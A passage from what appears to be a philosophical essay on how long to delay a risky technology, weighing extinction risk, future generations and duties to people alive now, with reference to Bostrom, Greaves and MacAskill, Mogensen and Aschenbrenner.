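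Including them could make the best wait much longer. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Deaths from cancer and old age then don't affect the calculation, because they don't threaten the species. With the same 20% starting risk, falling by 20% a year, the best wait is about 17 years, or about 29 years if the risk falls by only 10% a year.

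The argument for waiting that appeals to the loss of future generations doesn't depend on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so nobody has killed them or violated their rights. Their absence may still be an enormous loss, but it isn't the kind of harm that the constraint against doing harm forbids.

About a billion people would die during a 17-year wait, and it isn't obvious that the size of the future determines what we owe them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the future is so much larger than the present that the best ways of improving it are vastly better than the best ways of helping people soon, and that we therefore ought to choose what is best for the far future. Discussing this argument in *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen asks whether an option could be best in this sense without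 being what we ought to do. If it could, a government might still owe its living citizens a cure sooner than would be best for the far future.

Caring about future people doesn't always favor delay, either. Bostrom cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that faster economic growth could get humanity through a dangerous period sooner and improve its long-run chances, even if it raised near-term risk. The best wait depends heavily on how dangerous that period is. It would fall from 17 years to four if other dangers had a 2% chance of causing extinction each year instead of 0.1%.
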